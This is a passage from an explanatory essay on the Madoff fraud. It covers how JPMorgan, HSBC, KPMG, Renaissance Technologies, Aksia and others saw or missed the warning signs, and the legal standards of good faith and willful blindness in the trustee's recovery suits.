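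The second bank investigated in 1996, found no legitimate purpose for the transfers, and closed Madoff's account. It also filed a suspicious activity report, the notice that US banks must send the Treasury when they suspect a crime. Its staff say they told JPMorgan about the closure. JPMorgan made the client repay the interest but let the transfers continue, and they totaled about $6.8 billion in December 2001 alone. Much like a feeder fund, JPMorgan had a financial reason to avoid a quarrel. The client had a portfolio of about $2.3 billion and his own office at JPMorgan, and the bank expected about $15 million in fees for serving with Madoff as an executor of the client's will.

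Other employees doubted Madoff's returns when they considered whether the bank or its clients should invest with him:

| When | Part of the bank | What its staff found |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Private bank | They could not explain his steady profits and guessed that he was topping them up from his market-making business |
| 1998 | Private bank | The same client's reported investments, mostly with Madoff, had grown from $183 million to $1.7 billion since 1986, with gains even through the 1987 crash |
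| December 1998 | Fund of funds | A manager called the returns "possibly too good to be true" and saw "too many red flags" to continue |
| 2007 | Private bank and fund of funds | Madoff refused to meet either of them, and both stopped their reviews |

The fund of funds, which spread institutions' money across other managers, never invested with Madoff, and in 2007 the private bank also decided not to offer its clients investments with him. Both decisions were sensible, but no employee in any of these departments passed the doubts on to the anti-money-laundering staff in the United States, who could have examined the 703 Account.

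### The London desk and the $250 million limit

From 2006, JPMorgan's Equity Exotics Desk in London sold notes that tracked the value of a Madoff feeder fund. Some paid three times the fund's return. In a simplified example, an investor pays $100 for such a note, and the bank adds $200 of its own money and puts the $300 into the fund to cover its promise. If the fund falls by a third, the $300 becomes $200, so the investor loses everything and the bank loses nothing. If the fund falls to zero, the bank also loses its $200.

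Madoff's claimed strategy limited ordinary market losses, so the desk had little reason to worry about them, but it had strong reason to worry about fraud. In February 2006 a risk executive wrote that the real danger was that Madoff would turn out to be the next Refco, a brokerage that had collapsed a few months earlier.

In June 2007 the desk asked for permission to issue about $1 billion more in notes, which would have earned it $55 million to $70 million. The bank stood to lose about $1.14 billion if the funds collapsed. According to papers for the committee that met on 15 June, the main risk was fraud at Madoff's firm, but this was "extremely unlikely" and JPMorgan would be ahead of other creditors if it happened. Madoff had answered questions by telephone but would not let the bank inspect his firm. The investment bank's chief risk officer refused the request, writing that "we don't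 do $1 [billion] trust me deals".

Over lunch that day, another executive told the chief risk officer that Madoff's returns were rumored to be part of a Ponzi scheme. The chief risk officer emailed colleagues during the lunch and asked them to search for articles about it. The global head of equities found the rumor hard to believe because several regulators supervised Madoff. The chief risk officer replied that the same regulators had supervised Refco, and that "we owe it to ourselves to investigate further".

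The bank did little to investigate the rumor. A junior employee searched for the article and failed to find it. It was the 2001 Barron's piece, which discussed front-running rather than a Ponzi scheme, so the executive had either misremembered it or added something he had heard. On 27 June the chief risk officer spoke to Madoff by telephone and approved a total exposure of $250 million. The bank already had about $105 million at risk, so he more than doubled the amount it could lose 12 days after hearing the rumor, though he refused more than three-quarters of what the desk wanted. He seems to have decided how much JPMorgan could afford to lose if the rumor was true, so he did not need to find out whether it was.

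That August an employee on the desk compared a feeder fund's returns with the shares and Treasury bills Madoff claimed to hold, and found the market's performance "far away" from those returns. He was reassured by a second feeder fund that reported nearly the same returns, but both funds got their figures from BLMIS, so the match was not independent confirmation.

### How JPMorgan got its own money out

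After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the global head of equities ordered staff to reduce their exposure to hedge funds in general. The London desk asked the Madoff feeder funds for about $78 million in the first half of October. Meanwhile, the desk's analyst asked the funds and their administrators for documents proving that Madoff's assets existed, but did not get them.

On 16 October the analyst sent the head of the desk and others a long email. He wrote that neither JPMorgan nor the feeder funds could confirm Madoff's trades or custody of the assets, and he questioned Madoff's choice of a small, unknown accounting firm. Staff at one fund seemed almost scared of Madoff. He thought that Madoff's good results kept the funds' managers from asking him "any serious questions". The desk's head of due diligence joked that they should visit the accountant's office to make sure it wasn't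 a car wash.

The desk then tried to withdraw almost everything. It also wanted to cancel the link between its notes and the feeder funds, which its contracts allowed if it could not get satisfactory information. To get out of a contract, it told one distributor on 27 October to name all of Madoff's options counterparties by 5 p.m. the next day. JPMorgan's staff knew that this was a good question. Fairfield Greenwich had failed to learn those names in 18 years.

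Between the start of October and Madoff's arrest, JPMorgan reduced its money in the feeder funds from about $369 million to $81 million. It also spent $74 million buying back notes and canceling a related contract. It lost about $40 million when the fraud collapsed, instead of about $250 million.

The bank's withdrawals are better evidence of suspicion than the analyst's email, though the general order to cut exposure explains part of them. After withdrawing, JPMorgan still owed many noteholders whatever the feeder funds earned but no longer held the investments to cover it, so it could have lost heavily if Madoff had been honest and kept reporting gains. In late November a banker also refused to sell a contract that would pay JPMorgan $5 million if one of the feeder funds collapsed completely, calling it "very valuable".

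### One report in London and none in New York

JPMorgan's anti-money-laundering officer for Europe, the Middle East and Africa read the analyst's email and consulted lawyers. On about 29 October he reported Madoff's firm to the Serious Organised Crime Agency, a British police body, as the main suspect. He wrote that the firm's returns appeared "too good to be true - meaning that it probably is", and that JPMorgan was withdrawing its money as a result. In November he filed another report, about a plan to buy back notes, to protect the bank from seeming to help launder the proceeds of crime.

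JPMorgan's written doubts did not help Madoff's other clients. The 703 Account held about $3 billion when the officer filed the first report, and clients withdrew about $2.45 billion of it over the next five business days. On 4 November, $1.3 billion went to the two groups of feeder funds from which JPMorgan was withdrawing its own money. These payments left less cash for everyone else.

Several people in the bank came close to sending the warning to New York:

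- The European officer telephoned the head of anti-money-laundering, who was based there, did not reach him, and did not try anyone else on his staff.
- A British compliance officer sent the analyst's email and the 2007 committee papers to a senior compliance officer at the investment bank in the United States. The papers mentioned Madoff's New York banking relationship, but the American officer did not look into it.
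- The American officer discussed the matter with colleagues in a hallway. One of them searched the internet on his own initiative and found the two skeptical articles of 2001. The officer decided that regulators had probably examined such old concerns already.
- On 10 November a compliance officer in London asked what other business JPMorgan did with Madoff. A colleague replied that there might be a lot in the United States and copied in the American officer. Nobody checked.

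JPMorgan had no formal procedure for sharing suspicions between regions. On the day Madoff was arrested, the European officer emailed the New York head to say that this was the fund he had reported six weeks earlier and "never had a one to one with you on".

This is hard to attribute to a wish to keep Madoff's business, since the global head of equities had said that Madoff was not an important client to him and supported telling regulators in both countries. Each person seems to have assumed that telling a colleague was enough.

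A US report at the end of October might not have saved much, since most of the money left within a week, and neither the British report nor the second bank's 1996 report stopped the fraud. An earlier review of the 703 Account would have helped far more. JPMorgan put Madoff's fund at $15 billion to $20 billion in its own papers in 2007, and its staff could have checked where the money went.

### The penalties

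Prosecutors charged JPMorgan with failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and to file a suspicious activity report. They agreed to defer the case for two years and then drop it if the bank met their terms, which included paying $1.7 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) called this the largest forfeiture ever by a bank and said it intended to give all of the money to Madoff's victims. Prosecutors described the $1.7 billion as part of the money that left the 703 Account after the British report. JPMorgan also paid $350 million to its main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Largest Bank Secrecy Act Settlement in History* (2014).

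Lincoln Daily News reported that several experts criticized prosecutors for not charging any employees. JPMorgan said it did not believe any employee had knowingly assisted the scheme, and nothing in the statement of facts contradicts that.

### HSBC and the KPMG reviews

The British bank HSBC had a more direct duty to check on Madoff, because it was the custodian of several feeder funds. It acquired some of this business when it bought the Bank of Bermuda group in 2004. An HSBC company in Luxembourg had been custodian since 1993 for Primeo, the fund whose returns Merkin kept on file. In August 2002 it formally appointed BLMIS as its sub-custodian. As with Citco and Fairfield Sentry, HSBC was the custodian on paper while Madoff supposedly held the shares.

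HSBC hired the accounting firm KPMG in 2005 and 2008 to review how Madoff's firm received, checked and accounted for client funds. Bloomberg obtained both reports, and The Royal Gazette's *HSBC warned about Madoff ‘fraud and operational risks’ in two KPMG reports* reprints Bloomberg's account. KPMG identified 25 "fraud and related operational risks" in February 2006 and 28 in September 2008. The second risk listed was "BLM embezzles client funds", and the 18th was "trade is a sham in order to divert client cash".

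In these entries, KPMG was listing what could go wrong. It had no evidence that any of it had happened, though the entries look damning now. It described the risks in the same words both times, so some of the list may have been standard text. HSBC had told KPMG that nobody had alleged fraud.

KPMG compared samples of trades and account statements and found no discrepancies, but it did not test for embezzlement. It said that it was not auditing Madoff's firm and had not independently verified the information he and his staff supplied. A court filing in *In re Herald, Primeo and Thema Funds Securities Litigation* cites criminal charges that Frank DiPascali oversaw the forging of reports from DTC, the central share depository, to deceive a European accounting firm in 2005. The filing identifies the firm as KPMG. HSBC has also said that the reviews failed because of forged documents. The forgeries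 would not have worked if KPMG had obtained the records directly from DTC.

In both reviews, KPMG recommended that HSBC set up a process to monitor Madoff's monthly statements and reconcile them with clients' contributions. It also suggested tracing a sample of clients' trades back to the bulk orders. The repeated advice on statements suggests that HSBC had not acted on it between the reviews, though KPMG may have copied it from the first report. HSBC declined to discuss individual risks. It remained custodian, and the amount its client funds had with Madoff rose from $2 billion at the first review to as much as $8 billion by the second. Neither recommendation would have exposed the fraud if Madoff supplied the statements and the bulk orders.

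### A circle of confirmations

A Cayman Islands court examined the same weakness after Primeo sued its HSBC custodian and its administrator, Bank of Bermuda (Cayman). The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from the Cayman Islands, summarized the findings in *Primeo Fund (in Official Liquidation) v Bank of Bermuda (Cayman) Ltd* (2023). The trial judge held that a competent administrator could not confirm that assets existed by comparing two sets of records that both came from BLMIS. He found the administrator negligent from October 2002.

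The administrator could at first say that it relied on Primeo's auditor, Ernst & Young, which approved the accounts. But from 2005 the auditor would no longer rely on the work of Madoff's accountant. HSBC was also confirming that the assets were in custody based entirely on what BLMIS had told it. The trial judge concluded that the auditor's approval no longer gave any real assurance and that the administrator knew why, so he found the administrator grossly negligent from May 2005. The Cayman appeal court agreed.

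This finding was about carelessness, and Primeo still lost. The trial judge was not persuaded that Primeo would have left Madoff if HSBC and the administrator had done their jobs. The appeal court disagreed with part of that reasoning but ruled against Primeo on other grounds. According to Mondaq's *Privy Council Dismisses Primeo's Final Appeal in US$2bn Madoff Litigation*, the Privy Council overturned much of the appeal court's judgment but dismissed Primeo's claims for good.

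In a statement published by the Madoff Trustee, Picard alleged more than negligence, calling HSBC and the other defendants "willfully and deliberately blind to the fraud". HSBC replies that it did not know and lost $1 billion of its own assets. That loss is good evidence that the people who controlled those assets trusted Madoff. JPMorgan's traders, who did not trust him, took most of their money out. But HSBC's loss is weaker evidence of what its custody staff believed, because they may never have discussed Madoff with the people who invested or lent the bank's money.

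No court has decided whether HSBC was willfully blind. Picard sued in 2009 and by December 2010 was seeking $9 billion from HSBC companies, feeder funds and others. Settlements with feeder funds in the case have brought in more than $1.7 billion, but HSBC has not settled. On 30 September 2025 the bankruptcy court ruled for HSBC on part of the amount. Picard told the court that the two sides were still exchanging evidence as of 31 March 2026. City AM's *HSBC to cough up £230m over dividend tax-fraud claims* reports that the bank set aside £830 million in the third quarter of 2025 for costs related to Madoff.

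In 2010, Picard also filed two cases against the Swiss bank UBS and others, originally for about $1 billion and $555 million. La Villehuchet's firm is a defendant in the larger case. The bankruptcy court refused to dismiss the claims against UBS, and they are still in progress. A settlement with a Luxembourg feeder fund in the smaller case will bring customers about $498 million.

### Whether a bank can know what none of its employees knows

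JPMorgan's London analyst could not establish whether Madoff's shares existed. The statements of Madoff's 703 Account at the bank would have shown him that clients' money was paid out to other clients and not used to buy shares. If Madoff had claimed to pay for trades through another bank, the statements would still have had to show the money going there. Anyone who compared the analyst's doubts with the account statements could probably have worked out the fraud. The statement of facts does not identify anyone at JPMorgan who did.

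I don't think it is accurate to say that JPMorgan knew Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. Different employees held the two pieces of information, and somebody still had to compare them and draw the conclusion.

Showing that the bank had suspicions doesn't require combining what different employees knew, because the European officer filed his report on behalf of JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A., the same company that prosecutors charged over the 703 Account. US law requires a bank to report a transaction when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, and a bank can meet that standard even if no employee is certain.

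In the charge over JPMorgan's anti-money-laundering program, prosecutors accused the bank of failing to ensure that what its traders and foreign offices learned about clients reached the American staff responsible for reporting crime. If one department's ignorance of what another knew were a complete defense, a bank could protect itself by keeping its departments from sharing information.

JPMorgan's chief risk officer was responsible for what the bank might lose, and probably nobody who heard the warnings thought it was their job to protect Madoff's other clients. There is some evidence that the separation within the bank was convenient. The London staff who withdrew the bank's money knew that colleagues in New York had Madoff as a client. Executives from that New York group joined the 2007 meeting about fraud risk by phone, and the group later sent the chief risk officer information about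 Madoff's firm, so information could evidently cross the bank when its own money was at stake. But people who were trying to avoid the truth would be unlikely to search for old articles unprompted, or to ask in writing what other business the bank did with Madoff.

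## Firms that asked questions and left

JPMorgan's London analyst asked for proof of Madoff's assets in October 2008, about two months before the arrest. Other professionals with no better access had asked similar questions years earlier, and had withdrawn their money or declined to invest. The fullest record of their reasoning is a set of emails that staff at Renaissance Technologies wrote in November 2003. Renaissance is a Long Island hedge fund firm, founded by the mathematician James Simons, that trades on statistical models.

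### Renaissance and the other side of the trade

SEC staff found these emails in 2004 while inspecting Renaissance itself, and the SEC later published them with the names blacked out. Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* identifies the man who raised the alarm as Nat Simons, the founder's son, who managed the firm's Meritage fund. Renaissance had invested with Madoff through another hedge fund, but Renaissance's staff could read the account statements.

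On 13 November Simons told the investment committee that he was worried. A former Madoff trader had said in a job interview that Madoff cherry-picked good trades for his hedge fund clients. A consultant had heard a similar story and expected Madoff to be in serious trouble within a year. Simons did not understand why Madoff let his clients make so much money, or why he let Fairfield Sentry's managers collect $100 million a year "for doing absolutely nothing". He added that the auditor was Madoff's brother-in-law, which seems to have been a false rumor.

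Simons mainly feared that a regulator would accuse Madoff of something and freeze the accounts. He calculated that losing the whole investment would wipe out 80% of the year's profits. The investment had returned an average of 12.16% over three years. He proposed withdrawing the money unless somebody could quickly settle the committee's doubts.

He did not estimate the chance of a total loss. By his figures, a 5% chance each year would cut the expected return from 12.16% to about 6.6%, and an 11% chance would eliminate it. An investor can therefore have good reason to leave while still thinking the manager is probably honest.

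The next day a colleague asked about Madoff's fills, the prices at which he claimed to have carried out his orders: "who is taking the hit on the other side?" Suppose Madoff's clients buy shares for $1 billion that are worth $1.005 billion when the market closes. The clients have gained $5 million that the sellers missed out on. That can happen on any day, but if it keeps happening, somebody is repeatedly selling too cheaply. The trader's story was a possible answer, since cherry-picking would leave Madoff's other customers with the worse trades.

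On 21 November the firm's risk manager sent a longer analysis to a few colleagues. He had compared the option trades on Madoff's statements with the market's daily volume in S&P 100 options around the same dates, to find out how much money the strategy could handle. The SEC blacked out his volume figures, so the round numbers here only illustrate his method. If the index is at 500, one contract covers $50,000 of shares. If 30,000 calls trade in a day and half of them have the strike price Madoff chose, those 15,000 contracts cover $750 million.

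The risk manager's figure was also $750 million. He assumed that Madoff did every trade at that strike price, and that the strike accounted for half of the day's volume, which he called generous. Spreading the orders over three days would raise the total to a little over $2 billion. His colleagues had been discussing a fund of $5 billion to $15 billion. Comparing Madoff's trades with daily volume was a stricter test than Markopolos's comparison with open interest, because outstanding contracts build up over weeks, while Madoff claimed to have bought and sold his within a few days.

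The strike prices were also strange. Each time, Madoff's calls had the strike price closest to the level at which the index finished the day. Nobody knows that level until trading ends, so he would have had to sell billions of dollars' worth of calls in the last few minutes. (BLMIS had no such difficulty, because it made up the trades afterwards.)

Renaissance had earlier thought that Madoff traded options privately, as he later told the SEC he did. But its staff had since spoken to several dealers in private options, and none saw much volume in the S&P 100. Madoff had also said he needed several days to complete his trades, which the risk manager thought made little sense if the trades were private.

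He then considered a private dealer who sold Madoff his puts and bought his calls. This dealer would lose money if the market fell, and would be unlikely to take on $15 billion of that risk at the end of the day without protection. He could protect himself by also selling Madoff the shares. But the prices on the statements were so much better for Madoff's clients than the closing prices that the dealer would have lost money on the shares. Renaissance's account always showed gains, so the dealer would have lost every time. The risk manager asked his colleagues who might agree to that on $10 billion to $15 billion of trades, and concluded, "None of it seems to add up."

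He had noticed that BLMIS was formally the other party to every trade in the account. It could therefore record any price and quantity it liked, but it still had to pass the risk on to somebody "if he [Madoff] is doing these trades at all". This is the most direct suggestion in the emails that there were no trades.

The risk manager also found that option volume was three to four times higher than usual on the days when Madoff said he had traded. He saw this as a problem because so much extra demand should have given Madoff worse prices, but it also looked like evidence of real trading. Other traders must have caused the increase, and BLMIS may have picked busy days when it wrote the statements.

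### Why Renaissance sold only half at first

According to Varma, in *Madoff and Renaissance Technologies*, some of Renaissance's staff wanted to sell the firm's entire Madoff investment, while others were reassured that Madoff had survived an SEC investigation. They settled on halving the investment, and Newsday reports that the firm later sold the rest.

Varma suggests that Renaissance could tolerate losing 40% of a year's profits on an investment that otherwise looked attractive. If so, the firm decided how much it could afford to lose, as JPMorgan's chief risk officer did in 2007. Setting such a limit makes sense for an investor who sees a small chance of disaster, but not for one who is sure that the shares do not exist. The sale therefore suggests that Renaissance as a firm thought fraud was possible, and that its staff had not agreed on how likely it was.

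The emails also show some Renaissance staff making a mistake that the SEC's own staff made repeatedly. Renaissance had shown that Madoff's trades were close to impossible, but these employees still gave weight to an SEC investigation that had not tested whether the trades took place. They had no way of knowing how little the SEC had checked.

### Aksia, Société Générale and Peak Partners

In October 2006, Jim Vos and five former colleagues from the bank Credit Suisse founded Aksia, which researches hedge funds for investors. Some of Aksia's clients already had money in Madoff's feeder funds. McElhaney (2021) describes in *There Was No Money Machine That Could Pay These Returns* how Vos and his staff investigated Madoff in 2007.

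Vos and his colleagues met several former BLMIS traders and learned that the firm's trading business was barely profitable and far too small to produce the feeder funds' returns. This undermined a popular theory that Madoff was lying about his strategy but had some other real way of making money. Madoff found out and telephoned Vos to complain, then talked for nearly an hour about backup electricity and other irrelevant matters. Simon Fludgate, who was listening, held up a note telling Vos to ask for the firm's accounts. Madoff eventually posted a balance sheet, printed in gold on stiff black paper.

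Aksia also hired a private investigator, who watched the office of Friehling & Horowitz for three weeks. The office measured 13 feet by 18, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Jim Vos detected Madoff* (2008). The investigator found that the firm had one working accountant and a 78-year-old partner who lived in Florida. When someone from Aksia called, posing as a possible client, the accountant hung up.

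The inquiry took several months. In August 2007 Aksia told its clients in a report that it strongly suspected Madoff's fund was "for all practical purposes not audited", and it recommended against investing. Aksia considered four possibilities, from an honest business to a fraud. Its main objection to the fraud theory was that Madoff could hardly have fooled so many people, presumably including the SEC, for so long. Vos told McElhaney that clients earning 12% a year were hard to persuade to leave, and that he had needed solid facts to scare them out.

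Société Générale, a large French bank, apparently needed much less time. Its investment bank sent a team to New York in 2003 for routine due diligence, according to a New York Times article quoted by the New York Personal Injury Attorney Blog. The team heard Madoff explain his strategy and found that the numbers did not add up. The bank put BLMIS on an internal blacklist, which barred its investment bankers from dealing with Madoff, and strongly discouraged its private bank's wealthy clients from investing with him. A banker who knew about the decision described it to reporters after Madoff's arrest, so the team's reasoning is less well documented than Renaissance's. But the bank probably would not have blacklisted a successful manager without good reason.

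Peak Partners, a Geneva fund of funds, complained of a "total lack of transparency" at Madoff's firm. One of its partners worked around this by piecing together facts from outside sources, a method investors call the mosaic theory. Markopolos used the same term for his own work. Peak's account of its reasoning comes from Knab (2008), *Harry Markopolos submission to the SEC (November 7th 2005!)*, published 11 days after the arrest, so it is weaker evidence than an email from before the arrest. Other Geneva firms came to the opposite conclusion. Opalesque's *Madoff could cost Geneva up to $15bln* (2008) repeated a newspaper estimate that banks and managers in the city could lose at least $10 billion, a figure from the first week that probably included fictitious profits.

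Some firms stayed out because Madoff would not let them check anything. Balentine's *Trust but verify* reports that Madoff's representatives approached the investment adviser Balentine & Company in the early 1990s, and that Madoff refused to give the firm any access to his books. Other investors asked for a managed account, in which the manager makes the trades but the client's own custodian holds the shares. Such an account would have exposed the fraud immediately. According to *Madoff fraud puts focus on fund due diligence*, Madoff refused these requests even when it meant losing as much as $1 billion.

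### Why most of them kept quiet

Aksia warned its clients and Société Générale warned some of its clients, but neither firm seems to have gone to the SEC. Renaissance did not volunteer its suspicions either. Mike (2009) pointed this out in *Madoff, Ren Tec and What You Read*, when newspapers were praising the firm's foresight. Simons had asked the committee to keep his email confidential.

A few people did report Madoff, including a hedge fund manager who wrote to the SEC in May 2003. He said that nobody else in the market used the strategy successfully, that Madoff always had "replacement capital", and that these could be signs of a Ponzi scheme, according to *SEC releases 477 page report on how it missed Madoff*. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* also lists a complaint from an investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million. Many others had suspicions but took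 no official action. According to Markopolos's own timeline, published by RegCompliance Watch, an executive of the Chicago options exchange told him in September 2006 that several index-option traders also thought Madoff was a fraud.

Renaissance reportedly said nothing because it assumed the SEC was already watching Madoff. That was a reasonable assumption about a famous broker, and the SEC did get the emails by chance the following year. But Renaissance was relying on the SEC to act even though it had not sent the agency a complaint.

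Lack of proof was another obstacle. An anonymous insider at an Australian firm that narrowly decided against Madoff wrote in Firstlinks that a consultant's report had raised concerns. He thought it would have been close to impossible to call such a famous manager a fraud without full access to his business. A firm that was wrong to decline the investment would lose some profit, while one that wrongly accused a former Nasdaq chairman of theft might be sued and would look foolish. These firms could therefore leave on evidence too weak for a public accusation, although none seems to have cited fear of a lawsuit.

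The firms also had little to gain by going to the authorities. The SEC paid no reward for reporting a Ponzi scheme, as Markopolos had found. Aksia worked for the investors who paid it, and Société Générale's staff were protecting the bank and its customers. Neither was working for the other people whose money was with Madoff. Aksia did benefit from being right, but only after the arrest. Institutional Investor's Alpha (2010) reports that the Madoff warning sealed Aksia's reputation and that the firm had grown to 43 employees.

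The silence of the firms that left hurt the investors who stayed. Even a prudent investor who left early took cash that belonged to other clients. The Stony Brook Foundation, which supports a Long Island university and was once chaired by James Simons, reportedly withdrew part of its money in 2004 on his advice. According to a reader's comment on The Statesman, a student newspaper, the foundation's tax filing says that Picard accused it of withdrawing $3,135,671 more than it had deposited. People at the foundation had no way of knowing that the profit was other people's money.

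Firms that withdrew quietly gave the remaining clients no warning, and Madoff's prompt payments reassured people like Merkin. By leaving without complaining, these firms also helped preserve the clean record that had reassured some of Renaissance's staff and that Aksia found hard to explain away.

A complaint from Renaissance might not have stopped Madoff, since Markopolos's complaints did not. But Renaissance, unlike Markopolos, had account statements and was giving up a good investment by leaving. Varma thought its emails were the best leads the SEC ever received, because the people who wrote them were not writing to the SEC and had no motive to mislead it. The SEC would have found it harder to dismiss a signed complaint from the same people with the statements attached.

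### Whether the warnings were visible at the time

Critics of the feeder funds have to answer the charge of hindsight. Madoff's returns look absurd now that he has confessed, and people who avoided him for any reason can claim to have seen through him. In December 2008 an investor told PRI (2008) that nobody can make 1% to 1.5% month after month, adding, "So we didn't buy it." That may well be true, but it was easy to say once the fraud was public. Many firms also turn down managers who prove to be honest, but reporters don't interview them about those decisions.

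The later statistical studies have the same weakness. Forray (2009), in *The Rat Without a Tail*, found Madoff's returns nearly impossible, but she already knew about the fraud. Documents written before the arrest are much better evidence. Markopolos's first submission dates from 2000, the Renaissance emails from 2003 and Aksia's report from 2007. Markopolos, the Renaissance staff and Aksia worked separately and raised several of the same objections. According to Hedgeweek's account of the emails, the Renaissance staff used "widely available information".

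Some of this information had been in print since May 2001, when a MARHedge article (copy on the Madoff Trustee site) reported that Madoff had $6 billion to $7 billion, mostly from three feeder funds. A reader could have compared that sum with the daily volume of index options, as Renaissance did two years later.

The warnings were not equally visible to everyone, though.

| Warning | Who could see it | What it took |
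|---|---|---|
| Too few options for the money | Anyone who knew options | Published trading data and a few hours |
| An auditor with one working accountant | Anyone | A visit to the office |
| Share prices that always favored the client | Investors with statements | Comparing them with the day's closing prices |
| Strike prices that matched the close | Investors with statements | Comparing them with the index |
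| Refusal to let another firm hold the shares | Investors with enough money to ask | One request |

Fairfield Greenwich could have made all of these checks. It had years of statements and staff who understood options, and it had more reason to look than Renaissance did because it had more money with Madoff. A charity that had invested on a friend's advice could not be expected to do the options calculation, and an investor in Ascot who had never heard of Madoff could not have made any of the checks.

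None of these firms could tell which crime they were looking at. Renaissance worried about cherry-picking and a regulator's intervention, and Aksia treated fraud as one of four possibilities. The hindsight objection is therefore a good defense for a manager accused of having known that there were no trades, but a poor one for a manager who says he had no reason to ask.

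## What the trustee had to prove about knowledge

When a feeder fund withdrew money from BLMIS, the cash came from other customers' deposits. How much the fund has to give back depends largely on what its managers knew and believed. If they trusted the statements, the fund can usually keep withdrawals up to the amount it deposited. If they ignored good reasons to investigate, it may have to return part of that amount too, and if they knew there were no trades, it can lose everything it withdrew over six years. Picard and the people he sued argued for more than a decade about what he had to prove, and the answer changed in 2011 and again in 2021.

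### Which withdrawals the trustee can reach

Section 548(a)(1)(A) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee cancel payments that a firm made with intent to cheat its creditors in the two years before its bankruptcy. For BLMIS, that period began in December 2006. The intent that matters is the payer's, and courts generally presume that every payment a Ponzi scheme makes is fraudulent, even one to a customer who suspects nothing.

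The recipient's state of mind matters for the defense in section 548(c), which lets someone who took money "for value and in good faith" keep it, up to the value of what they gave in return. In *Picard v. Katz*, the case against the owners of the Mets, Rakoff (2011) held that customers had given value by depositing money, so those who had acted in good faith could keep withdrawals up to the amount of their deposits. He held that any withdrawals beyond that exceeded the value they had given, and thought customers would struggle to show otherwise. Picard can therefore recover fictitious profits from the two-year period without proving what the customer believed. In April 2022, for example, a court ordered members of the Sage family and their businesses to return $16.88 million in one of the cases that Picard classes as good-faith actions.

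Picard also wanted to use New York law, which the Bankruptcy Code allows a trustee to borrow and which reaches back six years. But Section 546(e) of the Code, known as the safe harbor, protects payments that a stockbroker makes to settle securities transactions or in connection with a contract to buy or sell securities. Its only exception is for deliberate fraud in the two-year period. Congress wanted to keep one firm's failure from disrupting the market, as it might if a trustee could undo years of completed trades.

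Picard argued that the safe harbor should not protect payments from a firm that never traded. In *Katz*, Rakoff replied that the wording was plain and that the payments were genuine from the point of view of the customers, except any who had taken part in the fraud. He added that Picard had himself alleged in his complaint a fraud of about $68 billion and 4,900 customers, and that unwinding transactions on that scale could well disrupt the markets. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld this reading in 2014 in *Ida Fishman*.

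According to the complaint in *Katz*, the defendants had made about $295 million in profits since they first invested with Madoff, but only about $83 million of it in the last two years. Picard had sued for more than $1 billion, and he could now recover most of that only by proving something about the defendants' state of mind.

### Willful blindness in *Katz*

Both sides in *Katz* agreed that a customer who knew of the fraud had not acted in good faith, and that willful blindness could also defeat the good-faith defense. Rakoff noted that even Picard did not seem to claim that the Mets' owners had knowingly invested in a Ponzi scheme. The two sides disagreed about inquiry notice, under which a customer loses the defense if he had information that would have made a reasonable person investigate but did not investigate.

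Rakoff rejected inquiry notice for three reasons. BLMIS was a brokerage, so Picard was liquidating it under the Securities Investor Protection Act (SIPA), and securities law generally requires proof of fraudulent intent rather than carelessness. Investors also have no duty to investigate their brokers. And Rakoff doubted that an investor who wanted to examine a broker's internal practices could do so. He held that Picard could recover deposits only from customers who had intentionally blinded themselves to red flags suggesting "a high probability of fraud".

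His last reason makes sense for a retired couple with a brokerage account, but much less sense for a feeder fund that charged investors for monitoring Madoff.

Rakoff also asked why investors would blind themselves to a fraud when their own money was in it. Picard argued that the Mets' owners expected large short-term profits and had protected themselves against the long-term risk. Rakoff called the allegations less than overwhelming but let them proceed, citing the owners' inquiries about fraud insurance and the hedge fund they had created partly to limit their exposure to Madoff. Willful blindness is harder to explain in people investing their own savings than in managers who collect fees on other people's money.

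Four months before *Katz*, the Supreme Court had defined willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent case about a deep fryer. One company had copied a rival's fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without telling him about the copying. The Court set two requirements:

1. The defendant himself thinks that something is very probably true.
2. He deliberately does something to keep himself from finding out whether it is.

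The Court said that this went beyond recklessness, and that a willfully blind person "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts". The fryer company clearly met the second requirement, since it had withheld the one fact the lawyer needed. It is harder to apply that requirement to a manager who merely fails to make a phone call. Rakoff relied on an older criminal case in which it was enough to have "consciously avoided confirming" a fact, and that wording more easily covers a deliberate decision not to call. Under either version, Picard would need evidence that the manager thought about calling and chose not to, which is very hard to find unless the manager wrote it down or told somebody.

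### Actual knowledge in *Cohmad*

Knowledge also affected whether a customer could use the safe harbor, which protects payments connected with a securities contract. According to Picard's brief of January 2026, Rakoff ruled in April 2013 that a customer who knew Madoff was not trading could not claim this protection, because he knew there was no real securities contract. The ruling is known as *Cohmad*, after a brokerage that brought Madoff clients.

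Rakoff required actual knowledge for this and rejected willful blindness as a substitute. He accepted that willful blindness is enough in some areas of law, but found that most authority was against it here, and he repeated that customers have no duty to investigate their brokers. He still found that Picard had adequately alleged actual knowledge based on the defendants' conduct, although they said they were innocent investors.

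A later case concerned Frank Avellino and Michael Bienes, whose firm the SEC had shut down in 1992. Tersigni's *Actual Knowledge Bars Section 546(e) Safe Harbor Defense* reports that the bankruptcy court refused them the safe harbor because they knew the trading was fraudulent. Horwitz, writing on the law firm Weil's bankruptcy blog, says that a recipient with actual knowledge loses the safe harbor even against claims of constructive fraud, which do not require the payer to have intended fraud.

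After *Cohmad*, Picard had to prove willful blindness to recover deposits that a customer had withdrawn in the last two years, and actual knowledge to recover payments going back six years. Evidence that the Fairfield Greenwich partners should have known is therefore not enough for him to recover the older payments, so they now argue that they did not know.

### The 2014 decision and the cases it ended

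In April 2014, Rakoff (2014) extended the *Katz* test of willful blindness to hundreds of other defendants who wanted it. His decision in *Securities Investor Protection Corp. v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC* applied the test to Madoff's customers and to people who had received Madoff's money indirectly, such as investors in feeder funds and the professionals who charged those funds fees. He called inquiry notice "both unfair and unworkable" for securities transactions.

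Good faith is normally a defense that the defendant must assert, but Rakoff also ruled that Picard had to include specific allegations of knowledge or willful blindness in his complaint, or the judge could dismiss it. Otherwise, he thought, a trustee could sue any investor who had ever withdrawn money from an apparently normal account. He considered the requirement fair because Picard could use the bankruptcy court's powers to demand documents and testimony before suing.

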